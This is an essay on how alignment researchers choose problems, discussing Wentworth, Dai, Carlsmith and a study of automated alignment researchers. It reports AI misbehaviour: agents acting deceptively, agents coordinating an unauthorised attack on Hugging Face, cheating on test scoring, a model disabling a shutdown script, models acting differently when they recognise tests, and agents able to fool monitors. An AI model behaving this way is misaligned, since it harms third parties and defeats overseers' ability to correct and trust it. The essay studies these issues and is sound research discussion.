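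| Permanent safety | Nobody ever loses control | It tries to control the future too tightly |
| Near-term safety | Nobody loses control in roughly the first few decades | It depends on what people do with their AI, not just on technical work |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection | Limits on its options, rules it follows and the ability to correct it may be enough |

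The weaker definition has odd consequences, which Carlsmith accepts. One developer could solve the alignment problem while a rival's AI was about to take over the world. A doomsday cult whose AI destroyed humanity would not have lost control in his sense, because the AI did what the cult built it to do.

Suppose a researcher invents a monitor that reliably catches sabotage by slightly superhuman AI systems but fails on much stronger ones. This monitor could be very valuable to Carlsmith, though someone who wants safety at all scales may call it a dead end. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems short of full superintelligence will help people make the next ones safe. He calls such help a transition benefit and says it ultimately matters most to him in the series.

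A critic can also reject the whole list. The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* argues that a superintelligent AI could meet goals like preventing human extinction and still do immense harm. It says people who care about AI safety should look at labour practices, misappropriated data, ecological damage and who profits from the technology. By that standard, the monitor is a distraction even if it works on AI systems of every strength.

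Some critics therefore think alignment researchers are solving the wrong problem because they focus too little on superintelligence, while others think they focus on it too much. As with the elevators, each group can be right about what its own aim requires. A defender of one aim can try to justify it by a further aim, but that soon leads back to the regress objection. In practice, critics can at least ask whether researchers' work serves their stated aim.

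### Work gathers where progress is easy

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, himself an alignment researcher, argues that most researchers in the field are working on the wrong problems. He thinks they choose problems that are easy instead of problems that plausibly stand between humanity and survival. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

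His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she realises that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon gets small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him.

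An invented example, not taken from Wentworth, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 80 of 100 new researchers choose a hard problem and 20 choose an easy one. After a year, 5 per cent of those on the hard problem and 80 per cent of those on the easy one have something to show, and everyone else leaves. Only 4 people remain on the hard problem and 16 on the easy one, so the share of researchers working on the hard problem has fallen from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

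The figures would be the same if the easy problem were the more important one. Wentworth notes that under his model, the easy things may be the right things to work on. Selection is a reason to distrust the popularity of a research topic, but it can't show that the topic is bad.

Wentworth also thinks individuals avoid hard problems before selection has time to act. His third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. People wouldn't see the failure, so they couldn't correct it or train the system to avoid it. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that she is making useful progress on a simpler version, or that her work is for near-term AI systems that will solve the harder problem themselves.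 Most often, he says, she just doesn't think about it.

Carol might give the same reasons if they were good ones. Wentworth writes that someone who flinches from a hard problem will always find another rationalisation, so a researcher can't show by argument that she isn't flinching. He refers readers to other posts for the arguments against particular kinds of research, but in this one he assumes that most of the field is searching under the streetlight and only tries to explain why. He doesn't count projects or cite real researchers who changed direction in the way he describes.

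Companies add another selection effect by favoring views of alignment that suit their plans. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build general AI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that the executive could stretch to permit racing, so the executive adopts it as company policy. The story is invented, with thinly disguised characters, but the incentive is plausible. It resembles that of the consultant in the earlier example, who profits if his client works on formulation A.

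Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He says that such people tend to see footholds as soon as they understand the hard problems. This observation comes from his own experience and may have another explanation. Like the elevator engineers, physicists may see footholds wherever a problem resembles the ones they were trained on. Footholds are also a kind of visible progress, so a new community that rewarded people for finding them could develop its own streetlight effect, particularly if most of its work was theoretical and had no experiments to correct it.

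### Today's models and tomorrow's threats

Another group of critics accepts that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, but objects to how researchers study that danger in current language models. A typical experiment gives a model two conflicting goals and an opportunity to deceive someone. If the model takes the opportunity, a researcher may report early signs of scheming. The critics reply that the model simply reasoned through the situation it was given, as it would any other puzzle. They want to distinguish an AI that pursues goals of its own from one whose training failed to produce the behaviour its developers wanted.

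This objection applies mostly to the final claim, that the model has a lasting goal. A single contrived scenario can show that a model is able to deceive people and that its training didn't prevent it from doing so in that situation. It can't show that the model has a lasting goal, because for that a researcher would need to find the same goal behind its behaviour in many different situations, including some where deception doesn't help.

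METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, seems to share some of this caution. Its *June 2026 progress report* put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It found that AI agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

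The critics also relied on a factual premise that no longer holds: that current models are too inconsistent to coordinate or to carry out deceptive plans over long periods. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI spent several days in July 2026 on a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

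The incident shows that agents of that generation can coordinate for days without authorisation, but not that they wanted power. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, describes long joint efforts to get cheats past a test's scoring. In the critics' terms, that looks more like a failure of training than like an AI with ambitions of its own. Hugging Face was attacked either way, so the distinction matters more for predicting what such agents will do next than for judging the harm.

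The incident makes it harder to argue that coordination among AI agents doesn't exist yet for researchers to study. But it doesn't validate earlier experiments. A researcher who drew too strong a conclusion from one contrived scenario in 2025 still reasoned poorly, even if later agents behaved as she predicted.

The same critics also argue that a charity's grant may achieve very little if a company would have paid for the work anyway. Evaluating current models, attacking them to find weaknesses and monitoring their behaviour all make a product safer to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to fund this work. Yet researchers often ask charities to fund it as protection against human extinction.

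A donor should take this complaint seriously, but it doesn't show that the work addresses the wrong problem. A monitor that catches sabotage works equally well whoever pays for it. The complaint is strongest for failures that customers notice, where commercial and public interests overlap, and weaker for failures that would appear only in much more capable systems or that a company would prefer not to look for.

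The critics also argue that safer products sell better and so finance more powerful AI systems. If those systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them, work on today's safety problems could make things worse.

### Solving a problem too early

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that work on highly legible safety problems may have little value or even do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow an AI system into use until someone has solved it. They are likely to overlook an illegible problem. Dai reasons that if researchers solve the legible problems sooner, leaders will release powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

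Suppose researchers will solve a legible problem in ten years and an illegible one in twelve. With extra effort they could solve the legible one in seven (the figures are invented). What this effort achieves depends on how leaders behave:

| | Leaders wait until the problems they understand are solved | Leaders release the AI in year 8 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | Release in year 10, with the illegible problem unsolved for 2 years | Both problems unsolved at release |
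| Extra effort on the legible problem | Release in year 7, with the illegible problem unsolved for 5 years | Only the illegible problem unsolved at release |
| Someone makes the illegible problem legible | Release in year 12, with both problems solved | Both problems unsolved at release |

In the middle column, working on the legible problem does harm and explaining the illegible one does a lot of good. In the last column, the ranking is reversed.

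The argument depends on the assumption that leaders would wait, which several readers who commented on the post doubted. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The Pentagon example is weak evidence, because an offensive chatbot is a much smaller problem than the ones Dai has in mind.

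Dai replied that the argument still works if one replaces "legible" problems with those likely to delay a release. That change makes the argument valid but leaves open how many such problems there are. His examples include a model that expresses a wish for human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons. A company might well delay a product over those while ignoring many other problems that its leaders understand well.

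Illegible problems are harder to illustrate. Dai gave no examples in the original post because he expected readers to dismiss any example as not a real problem. He later listed several in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to help with safety research, people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the problem of illegible problems itself. If a reader sees nothing important in the list, that may be because of a blind spot or because the problems are in fact unimportant. One commenter on the original post worried that legibility might be a fairly good guide to importance and that the argument would draw scarce researchers into "fruitless navel-gazing".

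In a footnote, Dai summarises an earlier argument by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for working on current models. Christiano argued that solving a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. His argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Dai responds by asking whether some problems are even less legible than aligning stronger models, and therefore safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter thought that this training method had made the illegible problems worse, which would count against it regardless of what leaders did.

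Part of the disagreement is about what company leaders and policymakers already understand. One commenter compared Dai's argument with a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who looks for technical work that will help AI companies' alignment plans. On the commenter's reading, both men want to work on what companies would otherwise neglect. But Dai regards most technical work on current systems as legible, whereas many people who do that work think leaders and policymakers haven't understood it yet. Both sides could test this by asking company leaders which unsolved problems would stop a release, and then watching what they release.

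Dai's charge differs from an ordinary wrong-problem error because the researcher may have solved a real and important problem. Dai worries about people solving such a problem too early, the opposite of Raiffa's fourth kind of error, which was solving the right problem too late.

### The case for working on present systems

Researchers who work on current models often agree that none of their methods would make a superintelligence safe, but they say their work can be useful without being the whole solution. Suppose there are five broad approaches to alignment, nobody knows which will succeed, and four of them need a way to see what a model is doing internally. Someone who improves transparency then contributes to four possible solutions, while someone who develops one complete approach contributes to one.

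That is a good reason to work on a component as long as the final solution needs it, but a later discovery could make it unnecessary, just as deep learning made much of the earlier research on computer vision obsolete. Transparency is also limited, because a very capable model may use concepts that people can't understand. Even so, some people who think most work on current models is streetlighting make an exception for transparency, which suggests that the defence is at least plausible there.

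The defence fails if a researcher uses it to justify her project and then overstates the result. She can say that her tool finds deception in current models and may help with stronger ones. If she tells a funder that it will find deception in a superintelligence, she needs further evidence, because the fact that every solution has components doesn't support that claim.

Her colleagues can also argue that only present systems can prove them wrong. A theorist can reason correctly about an imaginary superintelligence for years without discovering that real systems work differently, whereas someone who trains a model finds out within weeks that it doesn't behave as she expected. The history of neural networks gives this argument some support. Many people once dismissed them as mere pattern matching that made no progress towards real intelligence, but larger versions later did things the critics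 had thought would need a different approach.

But people remember that case because the networks succeeded. Most research that seemed irrelevant at the time probably was. Feedback from present systems is also informative only about the ways future systems will resemble them, so researchers can get clear feedback while working on the wrong problem. For example, a test may work on a model that is too weak to fool its examiners and fail on one that can.

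Carlsmith's hope of getting help from AI systems is a more specific defence. If such systems can do much of the later research, people only have to make the first useful ones safe enough and check their work, rather than solve the hardest problem themselves. Wentworth lists this argument among Carol's rationalisations. The disagreement depends largely on how well people can check the systems' work.

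Suppose an AI system proposes 100 solutions to an alignment problem, and 10 of them are sound. A team of experts accepts 90 per cent of the sound solutions and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, which gives 9 sound solutions and 18 unsound ones. One accepted solution in three is sound, compared with one in ten if the experts had picked at random. But if the system is skilled at making unsound solutions look sound, the experts might accept 90 per cent of those too. They would then have 9 sound solutions and 81 unsound ones, which is no better than picking at random.

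Wentworth thinks Bob's work on debate has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. But on Carlsmith's route, one of the main bottlenecks is telling good work by an AI from bad work that looks good, and debate is an attempt to make that easier. Worst-case objections to debate don't show that it will fail in practice. Bob still has to show that debate helps judges with problems as hard as alignment, since success on easy problems with known answers would be little evidence of that. Dai's doubts about whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy are also relevant, because experts have no agreed way to check a philosophical answer.

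The simplest defence of work on current systems is that their failures already matter. METR found in June 2026 that companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that its quality varied and agents could disable or fool it. It also found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Improving these monitors addresses an existing problem, even if the methods would be useless against a superintelligence.

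This defence changes the aim. A donor who gave money to prevent human extinction might reasonably feel that her money went to something else, and a researcher who applied for it on that basis can't answer her by pointing to fewer incidents this year. If the researcher had promised to reduce present harm, the donor would have no complaint about the choice of problem.

Wentworth could be right that too few people work on the hardest problems even if every project in the field is worthwhile. His charge is partly about proportions, so counting the projects that address each problem would help to settle it. But that requires deciding which problem each project addresses, and Wentworth and Bob would disagree about Bob's.

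## Checking an alignment research question before the work starts

Before she starts a project, a researcher can write down what she will measure, what she hopes to claim, and what would have to be true for the measurement to support the claim. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a good example to practise on, because it describes its measures in detail and many readers will want to draw a larger conclusion from the results than the paper does. Checking the study is easier now that it is finished than it would have been at the start.

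### Ten known failures

The automated researchers were AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Their job was to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing).

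Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote up a training method, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on data from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

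Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalises a method that does badly on any of them. If a method closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 57 per cent but its geometric mean is 40 per cent.

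According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations meant to make another misbehave, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

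### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the failures. These people had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best of the 30 human ideas, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

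On deception, Anthropic compares the average of the agents' best results over several runs, which was 85 per cent of the gap closed, with the average of all six human proposals, which was 20 per cent. Anthropic also reports on the same page that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which would mean the best human proposal closed more than 60 per cent of the gap.

The agents had two further advantages. They could see a score and try again, whereas the people submitted an idea and never found out how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of 5 points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 13 points too high. Chen and colleagues mention both advantages and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

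They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods, and people should refine them. In 30 further runs, the agents started from a human idea and did about as well as in 30 runs without one. This suggests the agents didn't need people to tell them how to improve a given score, but it doesn't show whether they need people to choose which score to improve.

### From the estimate to the larger claim

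Someone worried about future AI may want to conclude that automated researchers will also be able to fix failures that nobody has specified yet, in models that don't exist yet. The attributes of an estimand are a convenient way to compare that claim with what the study estimated:

| | What the study estimated | What the larger claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Ten known failures, each in one small open model | Unknown failures in later, more capable models |
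| Comparison | The best method found, against the original model | Automated research, against what developers would do otherwise |
| Measure | Benchmark scores | Harm when people use the model |
| Summary | Average share of the gap closed | Chance that a serious failure remains |
| Events that complicate the result | A method that damages the model's other abilities doesn't count | Further training, and months of use |

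For each failure, the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve, and they left out benchmarks on which it already scored above 0.9 or below 0.05. This is a sensible way to test whether a method works, but it makes the average gain a poor guide to how the method would affect a model that already behaves well.

The rule about damage to other abilities is looser than it sounds. After training, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check because its samples were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in the models' abilities, not that those abilities are unchanged.

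They have also narrowed their main claim. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They have since removed "Reliably" and added "Well-characterized". In the earlier version, they said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the newer one, they refer only to evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate, since fallible humans choose the benchmarks.

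To get from the study to the larger claim, a reader has to assume at least that:

- someone will notice each serious failure and build a test for it in time
- a better score on the test means better behaviour in use
- the model doesn't do well just because it recognises the test
- methods that work on small models also work on much more capable ones
- later training doesn't undo the improvement
- the agents don't cheat in ways that the monitors miss

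The study offers some support for the assumption about more capable models. Besides the tests on larger models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours it reached 65 per cent in a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test in this experiment.

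The evidence on cheating is fairly reassuring for these agents. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and they did not report any of the 39 as the winner. The most common trick was to resubmit the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers warn that a future agent might try harder to hide what it is doing.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A developer who trusted the first figure would have accurately measured only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

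Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining gaps. They say their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in use, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They point out that when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to work with. The larger claim depends most on someone noticing such failures in time, and the study provides no evidence about that.

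### A rival formulation

The agents' problem was to find a training method that improves the score on a given test. A rival formulation is to find a new model's serious failures that nobody has a test for.

Suppose a future model has 20 serious failures, 10 of which have tests, and agents can fix 8 of those 10 (the figures are invented). Twelve failures remain. Better agents that fixed all 10 would remove two more, while writing tests for five of the unknown failures would remove four if agents fixed them at the old rate.

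This calculation assumes that fixing known failures has no effect on unknown ones. If training a model not to be sycophantic also made it less likely to misbehave in unforeseen ways, the original formulation would look much better. The study can't settle this, because the researchers required each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the ones the agents had practised on. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and warn that a fix for one may not work on the other.

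In a follow-up, researchers could test it with few resources by letting agents work on seven of the ten failures at once and then measuring the other three. If those three improved almost as much as the seven, that would favour the original formulation. If they stayed the same or got worse, that would favour the rival. They could plausibly get worse, since Chen and colleagues note that mitigating one failure can worsen another.

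A more convincing but slower test would be for developers to fix every known failure in one generation of models and record which serious failures people discovered in the next. If most of these had no test beforehand and the earlier fixes hadn't reduced them, finding failures would be more urgent than fixing known ones. Chen and colleagues propose a related project, training a model to forecast the failures of each generation from what researchers knew about the previous one.

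### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

Both formulations need tests that measure the right thing. In the study, "power seeking" partly meant the choices a model made in text-adventure games. A reader who takes the term to mean an AI taking over a country should know this before interpreting the score.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this problem across the field in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers claimed.

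| | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Used a definition that experts dispute | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% of benchmarks |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% of benchmarks |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it names | 53.4% of benchmarks |

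Only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1 per cent of the total, are often meant to measure disputed qualities such as harmlessness.

These figures describe what the designers reported, which isn't quite the same as how good their benchmarks are. A benchmark could measure honesty well even if its designers never argued that it does, and an argument they did make could be bad. The experts also had to use their judgment, and when two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, so practice may have improved since.

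Chen and colleagues checked their benchmarks more carefully than most. Before accepting one, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to make sure that the answers were correct and the questions provoked the intended behaviour.

They could also have checked how the scores relate to one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the standard approach, which comes from psychology. Scores on tests of the same quality should agree with one another, and agree less with scores on tests of other qualities. If models that do well on one deception benchmark do just as well on tests of jailbreaks and bias as on other deception benchmarks, the deception benchmarks may be measuring a general tendency to behave cautiously.

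### A change of problem at Google DeepMind

Researchers sometimes discover that they have been improving the wrong measure. A sparse autoencoder redescribes a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could recognise, but they usually judged the autoencoder by how accurately it could rebuild the original activity from a few features.

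In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing an autoencoder on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some classifiers used a few of the autoencoder's features, while others were linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the model's raw internal signals. The researchers expected the features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

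They found the opposite. Given one harmful and one harmless request from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would rate the harmful one higher about 999 times in 1,000. Classifiers with about 20 features learned the training examples but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods did just as well on similar tasks. The two groups shared some members, so their findings aren't fully independent. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how researchers were "initially tricked" by promising results that disappeared when they compared the tool with a stronger alternative.

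*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how misleading the usual measure, reconstruction quality, can be. The researchers made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Someone could have kept improving the reconstruction without learning whether the features were real.

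After their experiment, Smith and colleagues gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They didn't call the tool useless, but they said they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. As in Duhem's argument, the bad result could be due to the tool or to the researchers' assumptions about the task.

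In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know about, but are especially good at discovering ones they don't. One of Smith and colleagues' own findings fits this view. They used the autoencoder to find that only the harmless requests in their original training data contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected this before comparing the methods, and the correction also helped the linear probe. If Peng and colleagues are right, sparse autoencoders might be more useful for finding unspecified failures than for fixing known ones.

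### Proxy tasks and their critics

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues, from the same team at Google DeepMind, turned this experience into a general method. A researcher first names her "North Star", the goal that matters for making advanced AI go well. She then picks a proxy task that she can carry out on today's models and that gives an objective result. Before starting, she asks whether success on the task would make her believe she was closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, she needs another task. By this standard, improving reconstruction was a poor task for research on sparse autoencoders, because nobody could say how much improvement was enough or what it would allow people to do.

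They also advise trying simple methods first. In one of their studies, a model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A team that began by searching the model's internals for a desire to survive could have spent months on the wrong problem.

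*Balancing rigor and utility* supports the general approach but objects that it doesn't explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task has stopped tracking the goal. Nanda and colleagues do warn about this problem. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model saying it is about to lie could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge. But a researcher who overlooked something when she chose the task may well overlook it again, so it would help to ask someone else to check.

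Other critics think the new problem is the wrong one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers can measure their progress on practical tasks, the measurements crowd out the attempt to understand models. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post doubted that anyone can plan an important discovery by asking how it will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

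Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. They think too many researchers choose it because they enjoy it, but give no figures.

### Starting from a safety case

A researcher can also start from a decision someone has to make. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers took an interest. To write a safety case, a developer states the conclusion she needs and breaks it down into smaller claims that together would support it, until each claim is specific enough to support directly with evidence. Any claim that still lacks evidence gives her a research question.

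Suppose a shop wants to use one of the models from Chen and colleagues' study to advise customers, and needs to show that the model won't mislead them into buying things. The study measured deception by whether a model states something it knows to be untrue, so it provides evidence about one way of misleading customers. But the model could also mislead a customer by not mentioning that a washing machine breaks down after a year. The deception benchmarks weren't designed to measure such omissions, so the shop's researchers should ask how often the model leaves out important facts and how to train it not to.

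Someone trying to improve the deception score might not think of this question. A developer writing the safety case reaches it by starting from what could happen to a customer. But the developer can still leave a claim out of the argument, just as the elevator engineers left out boredom. A safety case for a shop assistant is also unlikely to lead to questions about superintelligence.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility. If AI agents do much of the alignment research, their results and the safety assessment built on them could both look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody detects. Developers would then release a badly aligned model while believing they had succeeded. This could happen even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work, because much of alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard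 to supervise. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to start with failures that have benchmarks. Benchmarks make errors in the training easier to catch, but deciding which failures need a benchmark is also a vague task that is hard to supervise.

### When to explore first

Researchers can't run these checks until they have a question, and they often find one late. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team picks an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries things until it understands what is going on, using objective tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end. Nanda and colleagues consider the team unusually successful at this kind of research, but don't expect most researchers to manage with so little structure.

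For everyone else, they suggest a time limit. A researcher explores freely for a period set in advance, then has to show that the findings help with some proxy task, which she may choose afterwards. Their own team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. A researcher who wants to continue without a proxy task should set another time limit, but only once.

An early check can also give the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in sparse autoencoders from a fixable one. If they had run their test on the first crude versions, a bad result would have meant even less. It would be reasonable to ask only for a rough formulation during exploration, and to leave the full list of assumptions until the researcher wants to commit a lot of money or make a claim others will rely on.

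When agents run the experiments, checking the benchmarks is more worthwhile than checking each method. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, excluding computing time for training, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, while a person who spent one eight-hour day checking the project would cost $1,200. It makes little sense to spend a day examining each method when an agent can just try it. But flaws in the benchmarks affect every method, so a day spent checking the benchmarks could improve all of the roughly 150 attempts.

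None of the studies described here compared alignment projects that went through such checks with similar projects that didn't. Google DeepMind's change of direction shows that a practical test can persuade researchers to drop a problem, but not that their next problem was better. Researchers could run a small trial cheaply with agents. They could plant a flaw in a benchmark, such as ending every harmless request with a question mark, have half the agents list their assumptions before they begin, and count how many in each half report the flaw instead of exploiting it. People might respond differently to the same instructions, though.
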